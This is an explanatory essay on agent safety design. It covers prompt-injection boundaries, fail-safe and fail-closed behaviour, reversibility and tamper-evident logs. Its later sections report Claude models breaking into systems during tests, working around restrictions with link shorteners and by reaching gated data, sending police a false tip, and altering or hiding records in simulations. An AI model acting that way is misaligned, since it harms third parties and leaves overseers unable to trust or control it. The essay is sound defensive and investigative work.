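CapLite completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent, but the boundary caused only part of the loss. In 43% of its failures on runs without an attack, the model's plan left out a necessary change. In another 38%, the system carried out all the planned changes, or answered a question that needed none, and still got the task wrong. Requests for confirmation accounted for 8% to 12%. The researchers counted each of these as a failure because nobody was there to answer, although Alice could have replied in a few seconds.

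### Tasks that depend on outside content

The main objection to strict boundaries is that an assistant is of limited help if it can't act on what it finds in an email or on a web page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found that planning in advance preserved at most 57% of even the larger models' performance. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studied systems with several agents, in which restrictions spread along with the data. It found that even an ideal arrangement of agents couldn't reliably prevent a loss of usefulness, so such systems also need controlled ways to release information.

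Many tasks don't require the agent to trust outside text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of filtering an online shop for pink shirts, which needs only the shop's own controls. Customer reviews are outside text, but a quarantined model can read them and return a restricted answer.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) identifies a clearer limit: an agent can't safely act on a value that appears only in untrusted content, because checking that value would require evidence from another source. The agent can still safely read the value and report it to the user. Some tasks in the study failed because the system hid parts of the screen that outsiders might have written, which sometimes included the buttons for sorting flights or cancelling an event. Better engineering could fix these less fundamental failures.

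For Alice's assistant, the line might fall as follows:

| Task | Can a strict boundary allow it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the stranger's email for Alice | Yes | The summary may be wrong, but it triggers no action |
| Sort messages into five folders | Yes | A malicious message can only get itself misfiled |
| Tell the stranger when Alice is free | Yes, with permission to release free times | Alice's request settles the action, and the gate can limit the content |
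| Pay a known supplier's invoice | Yes, if the amount matches an order | The account number and the amount come from Alice's records |
| Pay a new supplier's invoice | Not without outside confirmation | The account number appears only on the invoice |
| Do whatever an email asks | No | The email's author chooses the actions |

A user can relax the last restriction by deliberately trusting a particular text. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of telling an agent to follow a recipe, which authorises the actions in the recipe within a limited scope. The agent might be able to add ingredients to a shopping basket but not open files. Whoever wrote the recipe can still choose any action within that scope, so the protection depends on how narrow the scope is.

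Better engineering can also make confinement temporary. *APPA* (2026) describes how an agent can become stuck once it has read untrusted data, because every later step inherits the restriction. Its agent inspects such data in a separate, confined branch, so the main task keeps its powers. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks in two sets of tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Those runs covered only the attacks and policies the researchers chose, but the results suggest that confinement need not reduce an agent's usefulness as much as it did with CaMeL on small models.

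Even in a well-engineered system, a new supplier's account number needs evidence from outside the invoice. Alice could phone the supplier on a number she found independently and enter the account details herself, and the assistant could then prepare the payment. This works for an office that takes on one new supplier a month. An office that takes on 50 a day would need an automated source of trusted account details, because otherwise its staff would soon start approving payments without phoning anyone.

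## Failing safely

Like any other program, the gate between Alice's agent and its tools will sometimes break, and its designer has to decide in advance what happens when it does. If a broken gate blocks every request, Alice's mail goes unanswered, but if it lets every request through, a hijacked agent can send out her contracts.

Electric door locks pose the same problem. Lock makers call a lock "fail safe" if a power cut unlocks it and "fail secure" if a power cut leaves it locked. In a fire, a fail-safe lock lets people out, while a fail-secure lock may trap them. But a thief can get past a fail-safe lock by cutting the power, so it is safe only if the harm in question is people being trapped.

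*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security in terms of the harm its surroundings may do to it. A door fails on safety if it is locked and traps people, and on security if it is unlocked and lets in a thief. The panic lock on Smith's shop door avoids both failures because it opens only from the inside. This works because the people to let out and the people to keep out are on opposite sides of the door. Alice's agent can't separate clients from attackers this way, because email from both arrives by the same route.

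### Terms for what happens after a failure

Engineers have several terms for how a system behaves when part of it fails. The table applies them to the electric door during a power cut.

| Term | Meaning | The door in a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system enters a safe state, in which it does acceptably little harm | Unlocked if the concern is fire, locked if it is theft |
| Fail closed | When a check fails, the system blocks everything | The door stays locked |
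| Fail open | When a check fails, the system lets everything through | The door unlocks |
| Fail-operational | The system keeps doing its whole job | A battery keeps the lock and card reader working |
| Graceful degradation | The system keeps doing part of its job | The card reader stops, but a metal key still works |

Anyone can see whether a door has failed open or closed, but calling it fail-safe requires a judgement about harm. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "fail-safe defaults" for a form of failing closed.

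A safe failure still causes disruption. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a faulty train that stops. The passengers arrive late and the operator has to take the train out of service, but nobody is hurt. An aircraft can't safely stop in mid-flight, so its flight controls have to keep working despite a fault (be "fail-operational"), or at least degrade gracefully enough for it to land.

### What a safe state requires

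A designer who plans to rely on a safe state needs to establish three things:

1. The safe state exists.
2. The system can reach it from any condition it might be in.
3. Reaching it doesn't depend on the part that failed.

Whether a safe state exists depends on the machine. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note that a car or a helicopter can come to rest somewhere safe. An ordinary aeroplane can't stop in flight, but it can circle clear of obstacles, which is safe only until it runs out of fuel. A spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

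A system can also lose the ability to reach safety before it breaks any rule. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

An accident over Arizona in May 2016 shows why the third requirement matters. A student pilot turning an F-16 fighter at almost nine times the force of gravity passed out, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio and the cockpit sounded a warning, but both relied on the pilot being conscious. A computer called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which needed no input from the pilot, then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

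### Strong links and weak links

In some designs, the damage itself puts the system into its safe state. The best-known example is American nuclear weapons, which must not detonate if the aircraft carrying them crashes and burns. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) counts 32 accidents involving these weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation.

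Early engineers expected accidents to disable the weapons. They assumed, for example, that a fire would break a circuit by melting its solder, or that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. Plummer and Greenwood say that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit might spread the damage in unpredictable ways, and burnt insulation could let current reach a part that was supposed to be isolated.

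In 1968 the official in charge of military requirements set numerical limits. As Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, explains, the chance of a nuclear explosion larger than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in each accident. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories responded with a design that has three main elements:

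- A barrier surrounds the parts needed for a detonation and keeps out electricity and other forms of energy.
- A strong link is a rugged switch in the barrier. It lets energy through only after receiving a particular pattern of signals, often 24 of them, that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce.
- A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, but which fails early in an accident. It is often the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators, made from materials that melt at a fairly low temperature.

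In a fuel fire, the capacitor melts and permanently disables the weapon before the heat can break the strong link or the barrier. This requires no sensor to detect the fire and no computer to respond to it. Wolfgang compares this weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which breaks and releases the water long before the steel head could melt.

The design depends on the capacitor failing before the strong link, and the capacitor's lower melting point doesn't guarantee that it will. In the first generation, the capacitor was not always close to the strong link, so a hot spot could defeat the strong link while the capacitor still worked. Engineers therefore try to put the two together, so that they are exposed to the same fire.

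Testing can't confirm a failure rate of one in a million, because it would take far more parts than anyone will ever make. Engineers instead put two strong links of different types in series and aim for a failure rate of at most one in a thousand for each. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, provided that no single cause can defeat both. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, designers also weigh safety features against performance, and not every type of warhead has all of them.

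### A simple controller behind a complex one

Software has no part that melts like a fuse when something goes wrong, so a software system usually needs something to detect danger and respond to it. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor switches to the simple one when it detects danger.

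The computer scientist Lui Sha, who helped to develop Simplex, illustrates the idea with sorting. In the example from Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a faster one. They can still use the fast program safely:

1. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list, but cannot add, remove or change any.
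2. A verified checker reads through the result once to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The final list is correct whatever the fast program does. A bad program can only waste time, and the timer limits how much.

A flight computer is harder to check than a sorted list, since the monitor often can't tell whether a command is the right one. It can more easily check whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft safe after the command. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight software is complex, and the secondary controller uses methods from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the older methods can handle.

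The same arrangement suits controllers based on machine learning, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller doesn't need to offer the same functions. It only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the simple controller. In one of its case studies, this design kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

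*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, however, that the guarantee disappears if a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the backup. An attacker who takes over a shared operating system could also switch them off. *S3A* (2012) therefore puts both on a separate chip from the complex controller. Its monitor checks the computer as well as the physical machine, so it can respond to an intruder before the machine starts to misbehave.

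### Switching early enough

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while there is still time for it to act. Suppose a complex controller drives a car and the simple one can only brake. The car is moving at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, and the brakes reduce its speed by *a* metres per second every second. The car needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so the highest safe speed is √(2*ad*).

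In practice, the brakes take effect a little after the car reaches this limit, because the monitor checks only at intervals and the brakes take time to respond. Let *t* be the longest possible delay, and let *c* be the fastest rate at which the complex controller could accelerate during it. The monitor must switch before *d* falls below

*vt* + ½*ct*² + (*v* + *ct*)²/(2*a*).

The first two terms give the distance the car covers during the delay, and the last gives its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached. The table shows the result for a delay of 0.2 seconds and a possible acceleration of 3 metres per second every second, assuming the brakes work twice as well on a dry road (*a* = 8) as on a wet one (*a* = 4).

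| Speed | Latest switching distance, dry road | Latest switching distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h (10 m/s) | 9.1 m | 16.1 m |
| 72 km/h (20 m/s) | 30.6 m | 57.1 m |
| 108 km/h (30 m/s) | 64.6 m | 123.1 m |

The guarantee depends on these assumptions being correct. If the monitor assumes a dry road when the road is wet, a car travelling at 72 km/h could start braking 30.6 metres from the obstacle and still hit it at about 52 km/h. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method, which is to work out the conditions from which the simple controller can recover and then add a margin for how much could change before the next check.

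A wider margin protects against more mistakes but causes more false alarms. A car that braked whenever something came within 57 metres would be useless in a city. The F-16 system's designers treated false alarms as a danger, and their requirements ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

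To find an acceptable margin, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

### When a driverless car stops

The usual safe state for a driverless car is to stop, and two incidents in San Francisco show how this can go wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from investigators' reports. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over to the side of the road. It dragged her about 20 feet,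 and might have continued for up to 100 if it had not detected a problem with its movement.

Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Engineers call the state it was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the name, this only means a stable stop and need not be the least risky option.

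The car had already stopped, which was safer than the fallback it chose next. It chose that fallback using the same mistaken picture of its surroundings that had made a fallback necessary, so reaching safety depended on the part that had failed. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was moving again. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks the road. He also suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reluctant to let cars wait because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for stopping in traffic.

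Waymo, another driverless taxi company, had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, leaving cars waiting in the road for answers.

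*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area stalled 1,593 times, for more than two minutes each time. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to collect it. But one stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city cautions that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that most of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to Waymo.

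A simple calculation shows how a backlog like this can form. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all of them were working and each request took one minute, they could answer 70 requests a minute. If each of the 829 cars made a request every five minutes, about 166 requests would arrive in the first minute, leaving about 96 cars waiting. On an ordinary day, very few cars need help at the same time, so 70 operators may be plenty.

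Each car's decision to stop and ask may have been reasonable, but together the stopped cars blocked the streets. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, and such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. A designer therefore has to consider whether stopping is safe for the whole fleet and the city, as well as for one car and its passengers.

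Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a power cut. Its cars can then cross dark junctions without asking for remote help, its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes many of the requests, but it also removes a human check. It doesn't help with cars that stop for other reasons, and remote help may be unavailable in a disaster. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns that hundreds of stalled cars could block roads after an earthquake.

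### Agents that stop halfway

Stopping an agent can be unsafe too. Suppose Alice's agent is giving the office's 500 suppliers new reference numbers. It changes the supplier list, then stops before updating the invoices. A separate payment program then matches the old numbers on the invoices to the new numbers on the list and pays the wrong companies.

The standard solution for databases is a transaction, in which the agent groups its changes and the database applies them only when the group is complete. If the agent stops partway, the database discards the changes and keeps the old numbers. This meets the requirements for a safe state, because the old data still exist and the database can restore them without the agent's help. However, other programs may have to wait for records that the agent is changing. A transaction also can't undo anything outside the database, such as an email already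 sent to suppliers with their new numbers.

When a safety check stops working, a system can fail open, letting messages through unchecked, or fail closed, holding them until the check is restored. Suppose a filter examines each message for malicious instructions before the agent reads it, and the filter crashes. If one message in 1,000 is malicious and would cause £2,000 of damage, letting a message through costs £2 on average. If delaying a message costs only 50p, the system should fail closed. But the one-in-1,000 rate comes from ordinary days. An attacker who can crash the filter will send a malicious message immediately afterwards, so the expected damage is more than £2 per message and the case for failing closed is stronger.

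Failing closed is not always right, though. If an abuse filter fails on a service that receives emergency calls, blocking a real emergency would be much worse than letting some abuse through. For Alice's agent, graceful degradation may be better than failing fully open or fully closed. While the filter is down, the gate could let the agent summarise mail but not send anything or open private files.

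A model can also abstain by saying it doesn't know or by passing the task to a person. Suppose acting correctly gains *g*, acting wrongly loses *l*, and abstaining costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the model is right, it should act only when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a wrong payment costs nine times as much as a correct one saves, the model should pay only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This rule works only if the model's estimate of that likelihood is accurate. If the model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, each of those payments loses, on average, as much as a correct one saves (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

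Abstention depends on the model's judgement, which may be the part that has failed. The Cruise car, for example, did not wait for help because its software had misinterpreted the crash. A hijacked model can't be relied on to abstain, and Claude models have sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A rule enforced outside the model, such as refusing any payment that doesn't match an order, still works in these cases. Abstaining too often also creates work for the people who handle the tasks the model passes on, as Waymo's operators found.

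### Keeping mistakes reversible

An agent can't always stop before making a mistake, but designers can make more of its mistakes reversible. Syed and colleagues sort agents into four levels of risk, from those that could cause irreversible harm in areas such as healthcare to those that only look up information or write drafts for people to review. They warn against using safeguards meant for low-risk uses in high-risk ones. Four kinds of safeguard are common, and each has drawbacks.

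With staging, the agent prepares its changes somewhere they have no effect until a person or program has checked them. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that mistakenly deletes active files because they match the word "old". If the agent could only move files to a folder that held them for 30 days before deletion, somebody might notice the mistake in time. The office would pay for the extra storage, and a thief would have another month to steal confidential files that Alice wanted to destroy.

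Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a mistake. If the office saves a copy of its database every hour, restoring one may erase up to an hour of everyone's work along with the agent's error. If nobody notices the error for a week, staff have to choose between losing a week's work and repairing the records by hand. The copies also need to be out of the agent's reach, or a hijacked agent could delete them first.

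Spending limits cap the damage even when nobody has identified its cause. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent stuck in a loop that makes 10,000 unintended requests to another company's software. At 2p a request, this would cost £200, but a £20 limit would stop the agent after 1,000 requests. The limit has to apply to the combined spending of all agents, since ten agents with limits of £100 each can still lose £1,000. A limit can also interrupt a legitimate job halfway, so the job needs a point where it can stop safely.

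Some actions, such as sending a contract to a stranger, can't be undone, so a person should confirm them first. If Alice had to review 100 requests a day at 30 seconds each, she would spend 50 minutes on them and might stop reading them. If the approval gate asks her only about the four that can't be undone, she needs two minutes and is more likely to read them properly. The gate should use a fixed list to decide which actions need approval, because a hijacked model could describe any action as harmless.

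### Attackers who trigger the safe state

A safe state protects against accidents, but an attacker can trigger it deliberately. If the system fails open, the attacker can get in, as when a thief cuts the power to an electric lock. If it fails closed, the attacker can deny service to everyone who depends on it. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The designers had intended the cars to stay still when they encountered something they couldn't interpret.

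Password systems have a similar weakness. Suppose an office locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords. The rule makes guessing very slow, but anyone who knows Alice's username can keep her locked out all day by sending 240 wrong passwords. The office could instead block only the computer that sent them, although an attacker with many computers could then make more guesses.

Most types of strong link in nuclear weapons lock after a single wrong signal, and further signals can't reset them, so a false signal could make the weapon unusable. Designers sensibly accept this risk because an accidental detonation would be far worse than a weapon that doesn't work. If an office's mail system locked the same way, an attacker could disable it with one bad message.

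Designers can limit the harm an attacker does by triggering the safe state if they make that state affect as little as possible. If an email system blocks all mail when its filter crashes, an attacker can stop an office's mail with one message written to crash the filter. The attacker blocks only their own message if the filter examines each message in a separate process and sets aside any that crash it.

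It also helps to keep the most important functions running. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses Simplex to protect drones, which switch to their simple controller during an attack. The attacker can't crash a drone this way, but could still reduce its performance, perhaps enough to keep it from finishing its job.

The rule for leaving the safe state matters too. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a latched system, which stays under backup control until some further condition is met, from an unlatched one, which returns to normal as soon as the danger has passed. If a latched agent waits for someone to reset it, an attacker may be able to stop it for a weekend with one message on Friday evening. An unlatched agent recovers quickly, but it regains its powers while the attacker may still be there. A compromise would be to let the agent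 restart itself twice a day and require a person to approve further restarts.

Designers also need to protect the commands that change a system's safe behaviour. Waymo can tell its whole fleet about a power cut, which makes a backlog less likely, but an attacker who forged that message could affect every car at once. Checking the message against another source, such as the electricity company's reports, would make forgery harder but might delay a real warning.

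Repeated false alarms can also lead people to turn off the protection. Staff whose agent stops every afternoon may switch off the gate to get their work done, much as pilots might have turned off the F-16's recovery system. An attacker who can't get past the gate may therefore keep triggering it until the staff disable it.

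## Keeping actions traceable

After an agent does something wrong, its operators need to know what happened before they can repair the damage or safely switch the agent back on. Traceability means being able to establish afterwards what a system did, which component did it, on whose authority, and based on which inputs.

Suppose Alice's agent has sent her contracts to a stranger. A good record would answer all four questions:

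- What happened? At 10:42 the agent opened three files and attached them to a reply.
- Which component did it? Agent number 7, running a particular version of a model with a particular set of instructions.
- On whose authority? Alice's, since she asked the agent at 10:41 to answer the message.
- From which inputs? Alice's request and the stranger's email, including its hidden text.

The last two answers point to different people. Alice supplied the authority, but the stranger supplied the idea of sending the contracts. If the file server recorded only "Alice opened three contracts", she would be the main suspect.

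Traceability means having a record of what a system did, while transparency means letting outsiders see how it works or what it has done. A company could publish its agent's entire source code without keeping any record of the agent's actions. A bank could have a complete record of every payment and show it only to its auditors.

A record of what a system did may not explain why it did it. The log in this example shows that the agent read the hidden text and then opened the contracts, but the agent might have opened them anyway. If the office has kept all the inputs, an investigator can rerun the model with and without the hidden text. Models choose words partly at random, so this takes many runs. If the model opens the contracts in 90 of 100 runs with the text and in none without it, the text was almost certainly the cause.

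Anthropic has used this method on real incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They may have attacked because they believed none of the targets were real. To test this, Anthropic altered one transcript to give stronger signs that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that it was now more likely to do real harm but attacked anyway, so a mistaken belief was not the whole explanation.

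### Deterrence and its limits

Records can also prevent harm if people behave better when they expect someone to trace their actions. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson argues that ordinary security depends on value, locks and punishment. Most house locks discourage casual intruders but would not stop a determined burglar, and the risk of punishment makes burglary an unattractive career. He concludes that security depends more on police than on locks, and that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing attackers matter more than prevention.

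In the earlier formula for when an attack pays, *D* was the expected cost of getting caught. If *r* is the chance that investigators trace the attacker and *P* is the cost of the punishment, then

*D* = *r* · *P*.

Suppose an employee could steal £5,000 from the office, but if caught would lose their job and go to court, at a total cost of £100,000. A purely calculating employee wouldn't steal if the chance of getting caught were above 5%. If the office's records can't identify who did it, that chance is zero, and even the harshest punishment wouldn't deter the employee.

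*D* is also close to zero for many attackers on the internet. Some are anonymous. Others can be identified but live in countries that won't prosecute or extradite them, and some work for a foreign government. Lampson acknowledges that national security has no police or courts to punish attackers, which makes it more important to avoid mistakes there.

Punishment also can't repair irreversible harm. Catching the person who leaked a list of informers doesn't make the informers safe again.

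An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so a fine doesn't deter it. However, the company that runs the agent can pay a fine, and it is more likely to take precautions if others can trace the agent's actions to the company. A record of those actions also helps the company find and repair the faulty component, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Tracing actions depends on a record that the culprit can't change without being detected. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted in 1975 that computers could keep such a record, because an intruder can tamper with records stored inside the machine. Cryptographers have since found ways to detect such tampering.

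They rely on hash functions, which turn any amount of data into a short digest, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same digest.

In a hash chain, each entry's digest also depends on the digest before it:

1. The logging program computes a digest of the first entry.
2. It joins that digest to the text of the second entry and computes a digest of the two together.
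3. It repeats this for every new entry, so that *h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *x*<sub>i</sub>), where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the new entry and *H* is the hash function.

Suppose the second entry reads "sent contracts" and an intruder changes it to "sent greeting". The entry no longer matches its digest, but the intruder could make the chain consistent again by recomputing that digest and every later one. The logging program therefore regularly sends its latest digest to an auditor on another machine. The auditor can detect the change because the intruder's new chain ends in a different digest from the one the auditor holds.

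Checking a chain is slow. To prove that the first of a million entries is still present, the logging program has to go through the 999,999 entries after it with the auditor. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* uses a tree instead. The program computes a digest for each entry, then one for each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until a single digest, the root, covers the whole log.

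In a log with eight entries, the program can prove that entry 3 is present by sending the auditor the entry and three digests:

1. The auditor computes the digest of entry 3 and combines it with the digest of entry 4 to get the digest for entries 3 and 4.
2. Combining that with the digest for entries 1 and 2 gives the digest for the first four entries.
3. Combining that with the digest for entries 5 to 8 gives the root.

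If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has altered it. Doubling the size of the log adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log of *n* entries contains about log<sub>2</sub> *n* digests. For a million entries, that is 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event is present in a log of 80 million, whereas their program needed three kilobytes.

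A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Small proofs matter because they make entries easier to check, and a dishonest operator can get away with altering any entry that nobody will check. Crosby and Wallach assume that an attacker may fully control the machine keeping the log, and they rely on at least one honest auditor who keeps asking for proofs.

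### What a tamper-evident log can miss

Even a log with honest auditors reveals only some kinds of cheating.

| What the attacker does | Does the log reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or deletes an old entry | Yes, if an auditor holds a root that covers it | Nothing more, as long as the auditor checks |
| Shows two auditors different histories | Only if they compare roots | Publishing every root in one place |
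| Cuts off the most recent entries | Only if a root covering them has already left the machine | Sending roots more often |
| Writes a false entry | No | A separate record, such as the recipient's |
| Acts without writing an entry | No | A gate that refuses any action it hasn't logged |

If the logging program sends out a root every minute, an attacker can delete at most about the last minute of entries undetected. If the attacker stopped the program, the auditor would notice when the next root failed to arrive.

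An intruder who takes over the machine at noon can log whatever they like from then on, but can't change the morning's entries without detection. That answers much of the objection from 1975, since those entries may show how the intruder got in. It would not have helped if the intruder already controlled the machine when logging began, because they could have falsified every entry.

The last row of the table is a problem of boundaries, not cryptography. The gate between Alice's agent and its tools is a good place to keep the log, because every request passes through it. The gate should write one entry before it carries out an action and another when the action finishes. If the machine crashes during a payment, the first entry shows that the payment may have gone out, and someone can check with the bank.

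### Identifying agents and their principals

An AI agent needs its own identity and its own key for signing requests. Many offices would instead give it its user's password, which makes the agent and the user look the same in every log. The log should also record the versions of the agent's model and instructions, because the same agent may behave differently after an update.

The log must also show who the agent was acting for, known as its principal. Lampson describes authority with a relation called "speaks for". If agent 7 speaks for Alice about her calendar, the calendar program can treat the agent's requests on that subject as hers. The relation can form a chain when one agent passes work to another.

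Suppose Alice asks agent 7 to arrange a trip, and the agent uses another company's booking program. Alice signs a statement that agent 7 may spend up to £500 on the trip. Agent 7 then signs a statement that the booking program may reserve one hotel for up to £200. An investigator can check both signatures and confirm that no one passed on more authority than they had. If the program books a room for £300, it has exceeded its limit. Without the second statement, the investigator couldn't tell whether agent 7 had approved the price.

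A valid chain of authorization shows who granted authority, but not whether anyone used it well. A hijacked agent still signs with its real key, so its requests look genuine. To trace the attacker's influence, an investigator needs the exact text the model read. The log should include that text, every tool call and the result of each call. If a filter rewrites emails before the model reads them, the log should also include the originals.

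Asking an agent why it did something may not reveal the real reason, because its answer is more text from the same model. A hijacked model can give a false answer, and even a model that nobody has tampered with may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its action. In case studies by Anthropic, agents in simulated workplaces altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript. In the four real break-ins, by contrast, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done.

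An investigator can use a model's account of its actions as a lead, but needs to check it. If the model reports that it opened the contracts to find Alice's phone number, the investigator can look in the log to see whether it searched for one. The gate should therefore write the log itself and store the model's account separately, labelled as the model's.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents that show how much logs can reveal and how late they may reveal it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers without anyone intending them to:

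- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal.

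In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

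The tip went to a spam folder and never reached investigators. The site accepts anonymous tips, so the tip did not have to show that it came from an AI model. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their records.

Most reports date the tip to 18 July, though PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) gives 28 July. According to the police, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the first date or 62 after the second. Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

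Most of the reported incidents involved what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that a model which can't complete a task "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This doesn't mean that Claude usually responds to restrictions this way, because calculating a rate would require the total number of times Claude met a restriction, including the times it stopped. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs contained such behaviour.

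The transcripts let Anthropic reconstruct what the model did and see the gap in its instructions. They also gave Anthropic examples for testing new safeguards, and Rijo reports that the company's new monitoring tools blocked every case it had described. But the logs didn't stop the tip or alert anyone that the model had sent it. The tip landed in a police spam folder, which did more than the logs to limit the harm.

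Anthropic found most of these incidents through a review of transcripts that it began in July. A company can have a record of an incident and still not know about it, as Anthropic's search for the more serious break-ins shows. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found evidence of a fourth break-in that had been in its records since January, about seven months earlier.

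The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those 9.2 million transcripts, so reviewing logs on this scale requires automation. But the automated search could miss an incident that left none of the signs it looked for, and a model reviewing transcripts of similar models may overlook the same things they did.

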